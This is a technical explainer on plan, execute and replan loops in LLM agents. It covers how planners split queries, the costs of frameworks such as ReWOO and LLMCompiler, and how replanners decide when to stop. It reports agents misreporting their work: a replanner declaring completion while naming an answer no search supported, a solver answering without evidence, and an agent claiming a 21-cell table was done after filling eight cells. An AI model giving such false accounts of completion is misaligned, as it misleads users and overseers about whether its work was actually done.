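# Plan, execute and replan loops in LLM agents: how they judge evidence, use tools and stop too early

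## What is a plan, execute and replan loop?

A plan, execute and replan loop is a way of running a language model on a task too large for a single reply. The program first calls the model to write a list of steps. Another part of the program carries out a step with tools such as a web search, and then the model is called again to read the result and either revise the list or write the final answer. Developers use these loops mainly for research questions, where nobody knows in advance how many searches an answer will take. The program therefore needs a way to determine when to stop searching, and it can stop too early or too late.

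### Models, tools and harnesses

A language model continues the text it is given. By itself it cannot look anything up, so it works from its prompt and its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Retrieval-augmented generation is the simplest way to let it use other sources. A program searches a collection of documents with the user's question and pastes the best matches into the prompt, and the model answers from them. The basic version searches once, before the model has read anything.

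One search is not enough for many multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on several facts (each fact is a hop). *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The task is to find the elevation of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. An agent must first find out that this area is the High Plains before it can search for the elevation.

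To do this, the model has to choose its own searches as it goes. It requests each one with a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and puts the result, called the observation, into the next prompt. A language model that runs in such a cycle is called an agent, though usage varies. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats it as the software surrounding the agent. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, reports a recurring finding that the harness, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

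The harness also enforces the budget, a cap on steps, tool calls, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

### Thinking, acting and observing

The ReAct loop is the simplest form of agent. Yao and colleagues gave Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page by name, look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer. They also let the model write "thoughts", free text that changes nothing outside the prompt. The model writes a thought and an action, the harness returns an observation, and the cycle repeats until the model takes the finish action or reaches a step limit. The limit was seven steps for questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark.

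To teach the format, Yao and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, one of which answers the Colorado question in five actions. Its first thought lists the steps: find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation. The first action opens the orogeny's page, but the opening sentences don't mention the eastern sector, so the second action looks up that phrase and finds the High Plains. The third searches for "High Plains" and finds that the name covers two regions. The fourth searches for the American one, whose page gives an elevation range of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the fifth submits that answer.

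On HotpotQA, ReAct matched the reference answer exactly on 27.4% of questions, compared with 25.7% for the same prompts without thoughts and 29.4% for step-by-step reasoning without tools. It did better than reasoning alone at checking factual claims, with 60.9% correct compared with 56.3%. In a hand-labelled sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

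Researchers also disagree about why ReAct helped where it did. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, to prompt examples that closely resembled the test problems, and argues that interleaving thought and action did little. The loop has remained in use despite this dispute, even as handwritten examples have fallen out of use. *Deep Agents from zero* (Baeke, October 2026), a developer's tutorial, still defines a basic agent as a model calling tools in a loop.

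### Writing the plan first

The first thought in the Colorado example contains a plan, but the harness doesn't track it. The plan is just a paragraph in a growing prompt, and any later thought may depart from it. In a plan-first design, the harness stores the plan as a list, issues one step at a time and replaces the list when a model call produces a new one. The pseudocode below follows CloudWeGo's *Plan-Execute Agent*, the documentation of a current open-source framework.

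```
1  plan = planner(query)
2  record = []
3  repeat up to N times:
4      record += executor(first step of plan, record)
5      decision = replanner(query, plan, record)
6      if decision is an answer: return it
7      plan = decision
```

The planner and the replanner are each a model call. The executor is usually a small ReAct-style loop whose goal is to complete one step of the plan, so the newer design contains the older one. For the Colorado question, a planner might write one step to identify the area and another to find its elevation. After the first step returns "High Plains", the replanner can rewrite the second as a search for the High Plains of the United States.

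N limits the number of rounds, and the executor often has its own limit. In CloudWeGo's sample code, the executor can call its model up to five times per step, and the outer loop can run up to ten rounds. A single question can therefore use up to 61 model calls: one for the plan, 50 for carrying out steps and ten for replanning. The pseudocode doesn't specify what happens if N rounds pass without an answer. In ReAct, Yao and colleagues handled the same situation by dropping the tools, sampling 21 chains of reasoning from the model and taking the majority answer. This combination scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, better than either ReAct or majority voting alone.

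### Where the pattern came from

Planning before acting is much older than language models. The tutorial *Planning* traces the pattern to STRIPS and hierarchical task networks, classical AI methods that worked out sequences of actions from formal descriptions of a task. The language-model version developed over a few months in 2023 from a prompting paper and a hobby project.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, checked GPT-3's answers to 100 arithmetic problems and found a missing step in 12. To reduce these omissions, they put a sentence in the prompt asking the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose to 72.9%, from 70.4% with the usual instruction to think step by step. It reached 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and take care over intermediate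 results, so the plan accounts for the smaller part of the gain. The model did all of this in one reply, without tools or any new information that could have shown the plan to be wrong.

The hobby project was BabyAGI. Its maker, Yohei Nakajima, is mainly an investor and, as Fortune (2023) reported, had set out to automate an entire start-up company with GPT-4. He shared the original agent on 28 March 2023 and later a version pared down to 140 lines. The README of *babyagi* describes an infinite loop. The script takes the first task on a list, has the model carry it out, stores the result, has the model write new tasks based on that result, and reorders the list, so it replans after every step. No call in the loop checks whether the objective has been met, and Nakajima warned users that running it continuously could mean heavy use of OpenAI's paid service. LangChain's later adaptation, also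 called *BabyAGI*, stops when the task list is empty or the loop reaches a maximum number of iterations.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, combined the two ideas on 10 May 2023. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) credits BabyAGI and Plan-and-Solve as its inspiration and gives the pattern its usual name. LangChain adopted the pattern because users' objectives were getting more complex and prompts were growing to include more past history and instructions about tools. The first version wrote a plan once, passed each step to a ReAct-style executor and never revised the plan. LangChain listed revisiting the plan as future work and conceded that many of the improvements were "largely theoretical".

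By February 2024, LangChain's design included a replanner. *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) describes it as another model call, made after execution, that either finishes with a response or writes a follow-up plan. The post also covers two related designs, ReWOO and LLMCompiler, whose plans let one step use another's result as input. In a 2023 post, LangChain had named the extra model calls as the major downside of planning. In 2024 it instead advertised cost savings over ReAct, arguing that smaller models could carry out the steps and the large model had to run only for planning and the final response. Neither post supports its claim about cost with measurements.

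### Where it runs today

The most visible use of these loops in 2026 is in deep-research products, which take a question, search for several minutes and return a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT proposes a research plan, and the user can edit it before the search begins or interrupt the run to change its focus. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* lists the steps as plan, search, read, iterate and output, and reviewing the plan is optional.

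Google estimates that a typical task might take about 80 search queries and cost $1 to $3, while the more thorough "Max" version might use up to 160 queries and cost $3 to $7. The agent decides how much searching and reading a question needs, within a limit of 60 minutes on the Gemini developer service and 120 minutes according to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*. According to The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research Agent to developers with new API*, the agent reads its results, spots gaps in its knowledge and searches again until it reaches a satisfactory answer. The difficulty is that the model itself judges whether the answer is satisfactory.

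Other systems divide the roles among many agents. Liu (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, describes a system in which several planning agents explore sources before settling on a plan. Research agents then draft sections in parallel, gathering more evidence as they write, and a review of the assembled report guides local revisions. In development tests, combining several planners' perspectives helped, while refining the plan further had mixed effects.

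The developer framework CloudWeGo supplies the three-part loop ready-made. LangChain's newer library, Deep Agents, has a filesystem and a tool for delegating work built in, but developers have to switch planning on, as Baeke's overview shows. Explicit plans are therefore common in 2026 but not universal.

### Two ways to stop at the wrong time

BabyAGI runs in an infinite loop, while LangChain's first executor stops when it reaches the end of its list of steps, regardless of what it has found. An agent with a replanner instead judges when to stop.

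Premature termination means stopping before the evidence is sufficient or the stated goal is met. Chen and colleagues count "declaring a half-finished job done" among the failures that appear when capable models take on long tasks. On the Colorado question, an agent that stops after reading about the High Plains has completed only one of the two hops and must supply the elevation from memory, though its answer may still be right. The tool-free version of the same worked example in *ReAct* gives the correct answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. Scoring answers alone will therefore miss some early stops, because an agent can answer correctly without having looked long enough.

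Over-searching means continuing to call tools after the evidence is sufficient or the source has stopped helping. The repeated thoughts and actions that Yao and colleagues saw are a crude example. Searching can be expensive. Chen, Faria and colleagues note in *DR Tulu 2* that a single attempt at a research question during training often takes hundreds of searches. Every observation also lengthens the prompt. Baeke says simple loops fail on longer work partly because the context fills up with tool output and the agent loses track of what it was doing.

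Stopping too early and searching for too long both result from the same decision, so correcting one error can cause the other. In an invented example, a question needs six rounds of searching, and after each of the first five the replanner has a 10% chance of wrongly declaring the evidence complete. It then stops too early in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of runs. A stricter instruction that cuts the chance to 2% reduces early stops to about 10% of runs.

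But the same strictness will probably make the replanner slower to accept complete evidence. If it used to reject complete evidence 20% of the time and now does so 60% of the time, the average number of needless extra rounds rises from 0.25 to 1.5 for runs that gather complete evidence. If the budget is tight, the harness may end the run before the replanner answers. Reducing both errors together requires a replanner that is better at telling complete evidence from incomplete, and changing its strictness alone does not improve that ability.

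## How is a query split into steps that call tools?

A loop needs a statement of what the question requires before it can check whether its evidence is complete. In a plan-first loop, the planner writes that statement. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a study of ways to divide tasks, includes two prompts for a planner. Both are instructions to write a plan without carrying out any of it. One is for a numbered list of subtasks, and the other is for a graph in which each subtask has an ID, a description and a "dependencies" field listing the subtasks that must finish first.

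The form of the plan affects how many model calls a question needs and how long the user waits. Take the question "What is the difference between the birth years of the architects of the Sydney Opera House and the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao?" To reach the answer, 11, the agent needs four facts: Jørn Utzon designed the opera house, he was born in 1918, Frank Gehry designed the museum, and he was born in 1929.

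| Step | Has to wait for | Search round in a list | Search round in a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the opera house's architect | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| B. Find Utzon's birth year | A | 2 | 2 |
| C. Find the museum's architect | nothing | 3 | 1 |
| D. Find Gehry's birth year | C | 4 | 2 |
| E. Subtract | B and D | none | none |

A round here means a batch of searches that run at the same time. The counts below are for the case where every search succeeds and the model does the subtraction in the same call in which it writes the answer.

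### An ordered list

A list fixes the order of the steps but doesn't record the reason for that order. Nothing in the list shows that step C could run alongside step A, so the harness runs the four searches one after another.

Each search step takes three calls. The executor makes one to request the search and another to read and report the result, and then the replanner makes one. Four steps take 12 calls, and the original plan takes one more, for a total of 13. A plain ReAct loop would need five calls, four to request searches and one to answer. The plan-and-execute loop costs less only if the executor's calls are much shorter or go to a much cheaper model.

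The extra calls are useful because the replanner can add earlier results to later steps. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute*, a code walkthrough, runs the question "what is the hometown of the 2024 Australia open winner?" The planner's second step is to determine the hometown "of the identified winner". The executor receives the plan and an instruction to carry out the plan's first step, but not the user's question or any earlier result, so it would not have had the winner's name. After the first search, the replanner rewrote the step to name Jannik Sinner.

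### Placeholders instead of replanning

Filling in a name is a small job for a large model. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO* (short for "reasoning without observation"), gave it to ordinary code. Their planner writes every step in one call and assigns each result to a variable. If a later step needs that result, the planner puts the variable in the step's text, and the program substitutes the real value before it runs the tool. One last model call, the solver, reads the plan and the evidence and writes the answer. For the architects, the plan might look like this:

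```
#E1 = Search[architect of the Sydney Opera House]
#E2 = LLM[Name the architect, given #E1]
#E3 = Search[birth year of #E2]
#E4 = Search[architect of the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao]
#E5 = LLM[Name the architect, given #E4]
#E6 = Search[birth year of #E5]
```

The two LLM steps extract short answers from the search results. Without them, the next query could be "birth year of" followed by three paragraphs about an opera house, which would search poorly. The planner and solver each add one model call, for a total of four. The searches still take four rounds because ReWOO runs its steps in sequence.

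ReWOO saves more tokens over ReAct as tasks get longer. If the question, instructions and worked examples come to *c* tokens and each of *k* steps adds *o* tokens, a ReAct loop reads *kc* + *ok*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens, because it sends the whole history again at every call. ReWOO reads the initial *c* tokens about twice and each step's result once, or roughly 2*c* + *ko* tokens. With invented values of 1,000 for *c* and 500 for *o*, ReAct reads 10,000 tokens in a five-step task and ReWOO reads 4,500. In a ten-step task, ReAct reads 32,500 and ReWOO reads 7,000.

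On 1,000 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, Xu and colleagues found that ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and reached 42.4% accuracy, while ReAct used 9,795 tokens and reached 40.8%. Part of the difference in tokens comes from how agents were prompted at the time. Both methods used six worked examples, but ReAct's included long Wikipedia results and every call repeated them. ReWOO's approach would save fewer tokens in an agent that runs without worked examples.

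Xu and colleagues also labelled the causes of 100 failures of each method, sometimes giving a failure more than one cause. ReAct ran out of room in its prompt in 18 cases and ReWOO in none. But searches that returned nothing relevant contributed to 29 of ReWOO's failures and 20 of ReAct's, as one would expect, since ReWOO's plan can't react to a bad result.

### A graph with a joiner

ReWOO's variables show which steps depend on which. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, used the same information to run independent steps at the same time. The planner in their system, LLMCompiler, writes a graph of tool calls with placeholders such as $1. A scheduling program then starts each call, without using a model, as soon as the results that call needs are available. The planner streams its output, so the first search can begin while the model is still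 writing the second.

Every plan ends with a special call, named both "finish" and "join" in the system's prompt. It triggers another model call, the joiner, which reads all the results and either answers the query or sends the work back for a new plan. The planner can also use the special call to end a plan early if it needs to see some results before deciding what to do next.

In the architects example, the first plan would contain steps A and C and then the join. The joiner would extract the names from the two passages and trigger a new plan. The planner would then write two searches containing "Utzon" and "Gehry", and the second joiner call would do the subtraction. This would take four model calls and two rounds of searching, the same as a single plan with two extraction steps, as in ReWOO. Kim and colleagues used replanning for HotpotQA's "bridge" questions, where the agent must find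 one entity before it can look up a fact about it.

| Form | Model calls | Rounds of searching |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one search at a time | 5 | 4 |
| ReAct, several searches at a time | 3 | 2 |
| Ordered list, replanning after each step | 13 | 4 |
| ReWOO | 4 | 4 |
| LLMCompiler | 4 | 2 |

LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct. The largest speed-up came on a film recommendation task in which GPT-3.5-turbo had to look up eight films, and no search depended on another. Time per question fell from 20.5 seconds to 5.5. The speed-up was well below eightfold, even with eight parallel searches, because planning and answering can't run in parallel and together took 3.5 seconds. The batch also had to wait for its slowest search, which took nearly twice as long as the average one. On HotpotQA questions that compare two things, the speed-up was 1.8 times.

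It is less clear how much of this is due to the graph. Kim and colleagues also tested OpenAI's parallel function calling, which lets a model request several tools in one reply and was released in November 2023, while they were running their experiments. On the HotpotQA comparisons, ReAct took 7.1 seconds, parallel function calling 4.4 and LLMCompiler 4.0, so most of the gain came from searching in parallel, which doesn't require a plan. The graph should matter more when dependencies run several layers deep, because with parallel function calling the model has to be called again at every layer. Even so, on 113 such questions with GPT-4-turbo, parallel function calling took 19.3 seconds and LLMCompiler 16.7.

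### Plans within plans

The architects question also divides into two larger tasks, one for each building, each with two steps. A hierarchical plan keeps that structure. The hard part is deciding how far to split, since an agent fails at steps that are too large and wastes calls on steps that are too small.

In *ADaPT* (2023), the executor attempts the whole task first, and the planner divides it into subtasks only if the executor fails. Each subtask is then handled the same way. The planner never runs if the executor can answer the architects question unaided, but a weaker executor has to fail before it gets any help. The executor's own model judges whether the attempt succeeded, so a false report of success prevents a split that would have helped. The planner in *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a subtask that depends on other results only once those results have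 arrived.

Some newer frameworks let the agent decide how to structure its plan. CloudWeGo's *PlanTask* describes four tools an agent can use to create tasks, set dependencies between them and update them as it works.

### What the executor receives and returns

Executors differ in how much context they receive. LangChain's executor gets the plan and its own step. The executor in CloudWeGo's framework also gets the results of earlier steps, from a store that all parts of the loop share.

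A single step may need several rounds of tool calls. CloudWeGo's *Build Your First AI Agent with Eino ADK* describes how an Excel agent carries out one step, reading a spreadsheet's header row. The executor passes the step to a coding agent, which first lists the files in the working directory because its prompt doesn't give the file's name. The coding agent then writes and runs a short Python program to read the first row, and on its third model call it decides that the step is complete. CloudWeGo's default limit is 20 model calls per step, and an executor that exceeds it stops with an error.

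The replanner can judge only what the executor returns. LangChain's code keeps the executor's last message and discards the search results behind it. If that message leaves out a date or overstates a page's claims, the replanner can't check it against those results. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, has a similar loop, described in its documentation page *Plan-execute-reflect agents*. Its default prompt tells the executor to include all relevant raw tool output and not to summarise it unless asked. If the data are insufficient, the executor should state what is missing and not guess. This gives the replanner much better material, but the prompt grows with every step.

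### Where plans go wrong

Splitting a clearly worded question into steps usually causes few of an agent's failures. Kim and colleagues ran LLMCompiler three times on their set of 113 questions and traced only three of its 36 failures to the planner. One kind of planner error was giving a step the wrong placeholder as its input. But they had written the questions so that each fact appeared in the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and they had given the planner worked examples. A planner doing research on the open web has neither advantage, and its plans can fail in several other ways.

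A plan may lack a step it needs. If the planner leaves out the search for Gehry's birth year, every step can succeed and the evidence will still be too little to answer the question. The harness can also drop a step. In LangChain's *Reasoning without Observation*, an implementation of ReWOO, GPT-4o correctly planned two searches for the hometown of the 2023 Australian Open winner. The code that reads the plan doesn't allow the "#" character in a step's description, so it silently dropped the second step, the hometown search, whose description mentioned "#E1". The program passes a search result to the solver only where a later step refers to it, so the first result wasn't passed on either. The solver had no evidence, but it still answered "Belgrade, Serbia", the home city of the men's champion, Novak Djokovic.

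Other plans contain a step that no tool can perform. LangChain's list-form agent had a single tool, a web search that returned short excerpts. When the excerpts didn't mention Sinner's hometown, the replanner wrote a step to check the player's official profile, then three times in a row wrote a step to visit that profile or another page about him. The harness had no tool for opening pages, so the executor searched again each time and reported that the excerpts still didn't give the hometown. After the third visit step, the replanner reported that the necessary steps were complete and named Innichen, Italy, which appears in none of the executor's reports. OpenSearch tries to prevent such steps by telling its planner to use only the tools provided and to name the tool for each step. A harness can also check a plan against its tool definitions before running it.

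A plan written before any search relies on assumptions about what the searches will return. Xu and colleagues saw ReWOO look up a person on Wikipedia and then try to extract an age from a result that didn't contain one. When LangChain's version of LLMCompiler was asked for San Francisco's temperature raised to the third power, the search returned a description of a weather page but no temperature, so the calculator step that came next failed. The joiner then requested a new plan. ReWOO has no step that can request a new plan, so its solver has to answer from whatever the tools returned.

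The architects question contains a similar hidden assumption, that the opera house had only one architect. A page about the building may name both Utzon and Peter Hall, who took over the design after Utzon resigned in 1966. A plan with a slot for one architect has no step for choosing between them, and if the extraction step picks Hall, the next search will look for the wrong birth year.

A planner that writes every step in advance has to include many unnecessary ones when it knows little about its surroundings. Xu and colleagues give the example of a household game where the agent must put a vase in a safe, in a room with more than two dozen places to look. ReWOO's planner would have to write out a search of every place, whereas an agent that looks as it goes can stop at the first vase.

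The last common fault is a final summary step that runs even if the earlier steps found nothing. It is easy to miss because the step looks reasonable. CloudWeGo's sample plan for a report on AI in healthcare has four steps that find and analyse material and a fifth that begins "Synthesize the gathered information". If the first four steps find nothing, the fifth will still run and will probably produce fluent text. *Building a ReWOO reasoning agent by using IBM Granite*, an IBM tutorial by Varughese, goes further. Its planner is a template that inserts a book's title into three fixed questions, and the final summariser writes from whatever answers it receives, with no check that the searches found anything.

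In one test of ReWOO, Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. They took this as a sign that ReWOO is more robust to broken tools. But no tool had supplied any facts, so ReWOO's correct answers must have come from the model's memory or from luck. A solver that still answers without evidence is a risk for users who want answers backed by sources, because its correct answers look the same as its wrong ones.

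## How does the replanner decide to continue or to answer?

Unlike ReWOO's solver, a replanner can request more searches before it answers. In many frameworks, a single call to the replanner's model alone determines whether the agent has searched long enough.

### One round of the loop in Eino

In Eino, CloudWeGo's framework, the replanner decides by choosing between two tools. The harness first sends the question to the planner, which has to reply by calling PlanTool. PlanTool takes a list of steps as its argument and doesn't look anything up. Calling it makes the model write its plan in a form that the program can read. The harness saves the list in the loop's shared store. The executor then carries out the first step and adds the result to a record of executed steps. In the architects example, the record would now contain the fact that Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House.

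Next, the replanner reads the goal, the plan and the executed steps. If it calls PlanTool, its new list of steps replaces the old one and the loop repeats. The new list should contain only the remaining steps, perhaps starting with "Find Jørn Utzon's birth year". If the replanner calls RespondTool, it supplies the final answer and the loop ends. The loop also ends when it reaches its maximum number of iterations.

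The replanner can only continue or answer. A reply in ordinary prose stops the run with a "no tool call" error. Developers can't give the replanner a search tool, so to check a doubtful result it has to write a new step and wait for the executor to run it. It also has no separate way to decline. If the agent can't find Frank Gehry's birth year, the replanner can report this only in the text of its answer, and the harness treats that answer like a successful one.

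According to CloudWeGo, the replanner calls RespondTool if the agent has achieved the goal. No code checks whether it has, so the loop relies on the model's choice of tool.

### Finished steps and missing facts

LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs of connected functions, has a plan-and-execute tutorial that uses almost the same loop. The replanner returns either a plan or a response, and a short function ends the run if there is a response. The prompt tells the model to respond "if no more steps are needed and you can return to the user", and otherwise to list the remaining steps. A note attached to the output format relates more closely to the evidence, because it tells the model to choose a plan if it needs more tool use to get the answer. But neither the prompt nor the note requires the model to cite a result that supports its response.

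In the tutorial's run, the replanner named Innichen although nothing in the executor's reports supported it, which shows that this wording allows unsupported answers. Jannik Sinner was born in Innichen but grew up in nearby Sexten.

*IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for workers in injection moulding, which shapes plastic parts in a mould. The assistant's replanner is similarly prompted to finalise if "all necessary steps have been completed". But a step can be completed without producing the evidence needed. In the architects example, the search for Gehry's birth year could return only a page about his buildings.

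| Step | What the executor reports | Step carried out? | Fact found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the opera house's architect | Jørn Utzon | yes | yes |
| B. Find Utzon's birth year | 1918 | yes | yes |
| C. Find the museum's architect | Frank Gehry | yes | yes |
| D. Find Gehry's birth year | Results describe his buildings but give no birth date | yes | no |

All four searches have run, and the replanner can do the subtraction while it writes the answer, so the agent is finished according to the prompt's wording. A strong model would probably supply 1929 from memory and give the right answer, 11. If the two architects were obscure, the model would guess from the same kind of record. A careful model may read "necessary" as "necessary to answer the question" and search again, but the prompt doesn't require that reading. An explicit sufficiency check would test whether the record contains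 each required fact.

The LangGraph loop can also drop a requirement from the plan. Its prompt introduces the plan as "your original plan", but the program overwrites it whenever the replanner writes a new list. If one rewrite leaves out the step for Gehry's birth year, later prompts won't include it, and the replanner would have to infer from the question alone that a fact is missing.

As a partial safeguard, IM-Chat makes a separate model call, the Supervisor, before any replanning. The Supervisor reads the query, the plan and the results, judges whether the results are sufficient to achieve the objective, and returns "respond" or "replan". The replanner runs only after "replan" and can return only a list of steps, so only the Supervisor can decide to answer.

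The rest of IM-Chat's design weakens this check. The planner's and replanner's prompts both describe the information from tools as accurate and rule out any further validation. The executor has a fixed reply for tasks it can't perform, saying that they are out of its scope, and the Supervisor would see that reply under the heading "Completed Steps". The Supervisor may well notice the problem, but the heading wrongly suggests that the task was completed.

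### What reaches the replanner

Tool results pile up until they no longer fit in the model's context window (the most text it can read at once), so harnesses have to cut or condense them before the replanner reads them.

Cutting observations is the simplest method. In *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025) built an agent that helps engineers at the chipmaker Infineon investigate faulty devices. The harness trims the accumulated observations to half the context window. One of the models they tested, Llama 3 70B, could read about 8,200 tokens, which left about 4,100 for observations. If trimming removes Utzon's birth year, the replanner can't tell whether the agent never found it or found it and lost it. The replanner may order the same search again or fill the gap from memory.

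Another approach is to summarise the findings and list what is missing. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) does this in a system that finds sources in French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887. A planner splits the question into sub-questions, and an agent searches for each one, marking every passage as accepted, rejected or held for later. When the agent finishes a sub-question, a model call writes a briefing with fixed headings, including confirmed facts, confirmed dates, remaining gaps and search hints. Only this briefing carries over to the next sub-question. The replanner reads the briefing and the rest of the plan, and can change the remaining sub-questions or add new ones up to a fixed limit.

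In the architects example, a briefing might list "Gehry's birth year" under remaining gaps, and a new sub-question could then look for it. A listed gap is much easier to act on than a sentence within a long search report. Bian and colleagues tested memory and replanning together using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For questions that link documents through a shared person or other entity, adding both raised the share of relevant documents among the first ten results from 63.7% to 77.5%. Across all 1,752 questions, the share rose only from 77.7% to 80.1%. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from listing gaps.

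A briefing can also leave out evidence that the agent misjudged. In the full system, 36.8% of the relevant documents that Bian and colleagues counted as missed had come up in a search, but the agent had rejected them. The replanner runs before every sub-question except the first, so nothing acts on gaps listed in the last briefing. If the planner writes only one sub-question, the replanner never runs. This happened with 18 multi-hop questions, and the system failed on 13 of them (72%, against a base rate of 20%).

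*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by restricting which components can write to the record. Its agent operates desktop programs and websites, and keeps a list of requirements, the useful values it has found, and the evidence for each. Each requirement starts as pending, and only a verifier can change it to verified, or to invalidated if later evidence contradicts it. The verifier is a model call that can also run read-only checks, such as searching a file for some text or reading a spreadsheet cell. When the planner signals that the task is done, the harness treats this as a proposal and starts a final audit.

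In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of three annual conferences from 2013 to 2019, 21 cells in all. It claimed to have finished after filling in eight. The auditor rejected the claim and accepted the table only when it had all 21 cities. In a comparison run without the audit, many cells stayed blank, one contained a copied search query, and the agent used up its step budget.

The verifier still makes many mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 354 runs with the Qwen3.5-27B model, comparing its verdicts with those of the benchmark's own scoring program. It recognised 81% of the successful runs, while a verifier that saw only screenshots recognised 67%. Their reported scores imply a precision of about 0.72, so more than a quarter of the runs it accepted as done had failed. They also examined 83 runs that scored zero and attributed 30% of them mainly to the verifier.

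It is also unclear how much of StructAgent's success comes from the verified record. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 31.6% of tasks on its own and 62.2% with StructAgent. But an earlier framework, Agent S3, reached 60.2% with the same model. On web tasks the two frameworks were even closer, at 52.3% and 51.7%. Wu and colleagues found that their checks worked best where the evidence was a file, a web address or a program's output. Most research questions allow few such definite checks, because a page can mention an architect and a date without showing that the date is the architect's birth year.

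### When the replanner runs

Eino and LangGraph call the replanner after every step, and OpenSearch also re-evaluates its plan after each step. This catches a bad result early. If step A wrongly returns Peter Hall as the opera house's architect, the replanner can correct the error before the executor looks up Hall's birth year. But in Eino and LangGraph, the replanner can also answer too soon on any of these calls.

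Replanning after every step is also slow. The agent that Dobrovsky and colleagues built works this way, and it averaged 14 minutes per run, compared with 3.5 minutes for their ReAct agent. They tested the agents on 15 questions and used Mixtral 8x7B to score the answers from 1 to 5. The best replanning setup scored 3.07 and the best comparable ReAct setup 3.25, but averaged over all setups, replanning was slightly ahead, at 2.83 against 2.63. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and with so few questions the difference in quality means little, though the difference in time is harder to dismiss.

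Other loops run the replanner only after the executor has finished the plan, as in the design that LangChain described in February 2024 and in the tutorial *Planning*. This prevents the loop from stopping halfway through its plan, but also from using an early result to skip or correct later steps. As a compromise, Shipit Agent's *Mid-Run Re-Planning* lets developers set the planner to run again at a fixed interval, such as every three iterations. If the agent makes a mistake just after one of these checkpoints, it keeps working from that mistake until the next checkpoint.

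A harness can also replan only after a specific event. Developers can wrap a tool in Embabel's *ReplanningTool*. When the tool returns a result, the wrapper saves it, ends the current cycle of tool calls and triggers replanning. This suits tools whose results often change what the agent should do next. Koog's *LLM-based planners* include one that writes a plan once and follows it to the end, and another that asks a model whether the plan is still valid or the agent should replan.

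Failure is another common trigger for replanning. Daytona, whose sandboxes run code written by models, describes a data agent that checks each step with ordinary Python. The program moves on if the step succeeds; otherwise the model tries again with the failing code in its prompt, up to a set number of attempts. This works well for crashes, but searches rarely fail so visibly. A page about Gehry's buildings arrives without an error message even if it lacks the birth year, so a harness that replans only on errors would continue without it.

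### Repairing part of a plan

When the replanner finds a problem, it must decide how much work to redo. The survey *Work Agents* by Xu and colleagues distinguishes local repair, which fixes one faulty result, from replanning, which is necessary when something that later steps rely on has changed. Recorded dependencies show which later steps are affected.

Suppose the agent has completed all four searches, with Peter Hall as the opera house's architect, and then learns that the question means Utzon. Step B depends on step A, and the subtraction depends on steps B and D. The agent must look up Utzon's birth year and subtract again, but it can keep everything it found about Gehry. With a numbered list, the replanner has to infer these dependencies, and it may repeat searches whose results are still valid or, worse, leave Hall's birth year in place.

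If the missing fact is Gehry's birth year, a local repair is enough. The agent runs step D again with a better query and then subtracts. Repeating a search only uses more time and money, but repeating an action such as sending an email sends a second email. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the current state first whenever the effect of an earlier action is uncertain. They also distinguish between an action the agent attempted, a call the tool accepted, an effect that occurred, and an effect that has been verified. Records of "completed" steps often don't distinguish between these four.

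StructAgent chooses a repair based on the recorded evidence. The evidence may show that the last attempt produced too little proof, contradicted something already verified, failed in the same way as earlier ones or hit a fault in the environment. The system can then replan, retry, request another check, repair the environment or ask a person to take over. A repair counts as progress only if the verifier accepts its result.

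### How a loop can end

Few of the possible endings involve a check of the evidence.

| How the loop ends | Example | Is there a check of the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The replanner declares success | Eino, LangGraph | Only the replanner's own reading of the record |
| A separate check accepts the result | Wu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | Yes, though the check can be wrong |
| The plan has no steps left | Koog's simple planner, Daytona | No |
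| The budget runs out and the model has to answer | ReAct with majority voting | No |
| An error or a limit stops the run without an answer | Eino, LangGraph | No |
| The agent abstains | Wu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | Sometimes |

Systems treat an empty plan differently. In LangChain's adaptation of BabyAGI, an empty task list means the work is over. In the LangGraph tutorial, the program doesn't treat an empty list from the replanner as a response, so it returns to the executor, which crashes when it tries to read the first step. Daytona's agent sends the results to a summariser when it completes its plan. Similarly, the semiconductor agent runs until it completes its plan or reaches 15 steps, then uses an evaluator prompt to write the answer from the latest observation and the earlier steps.

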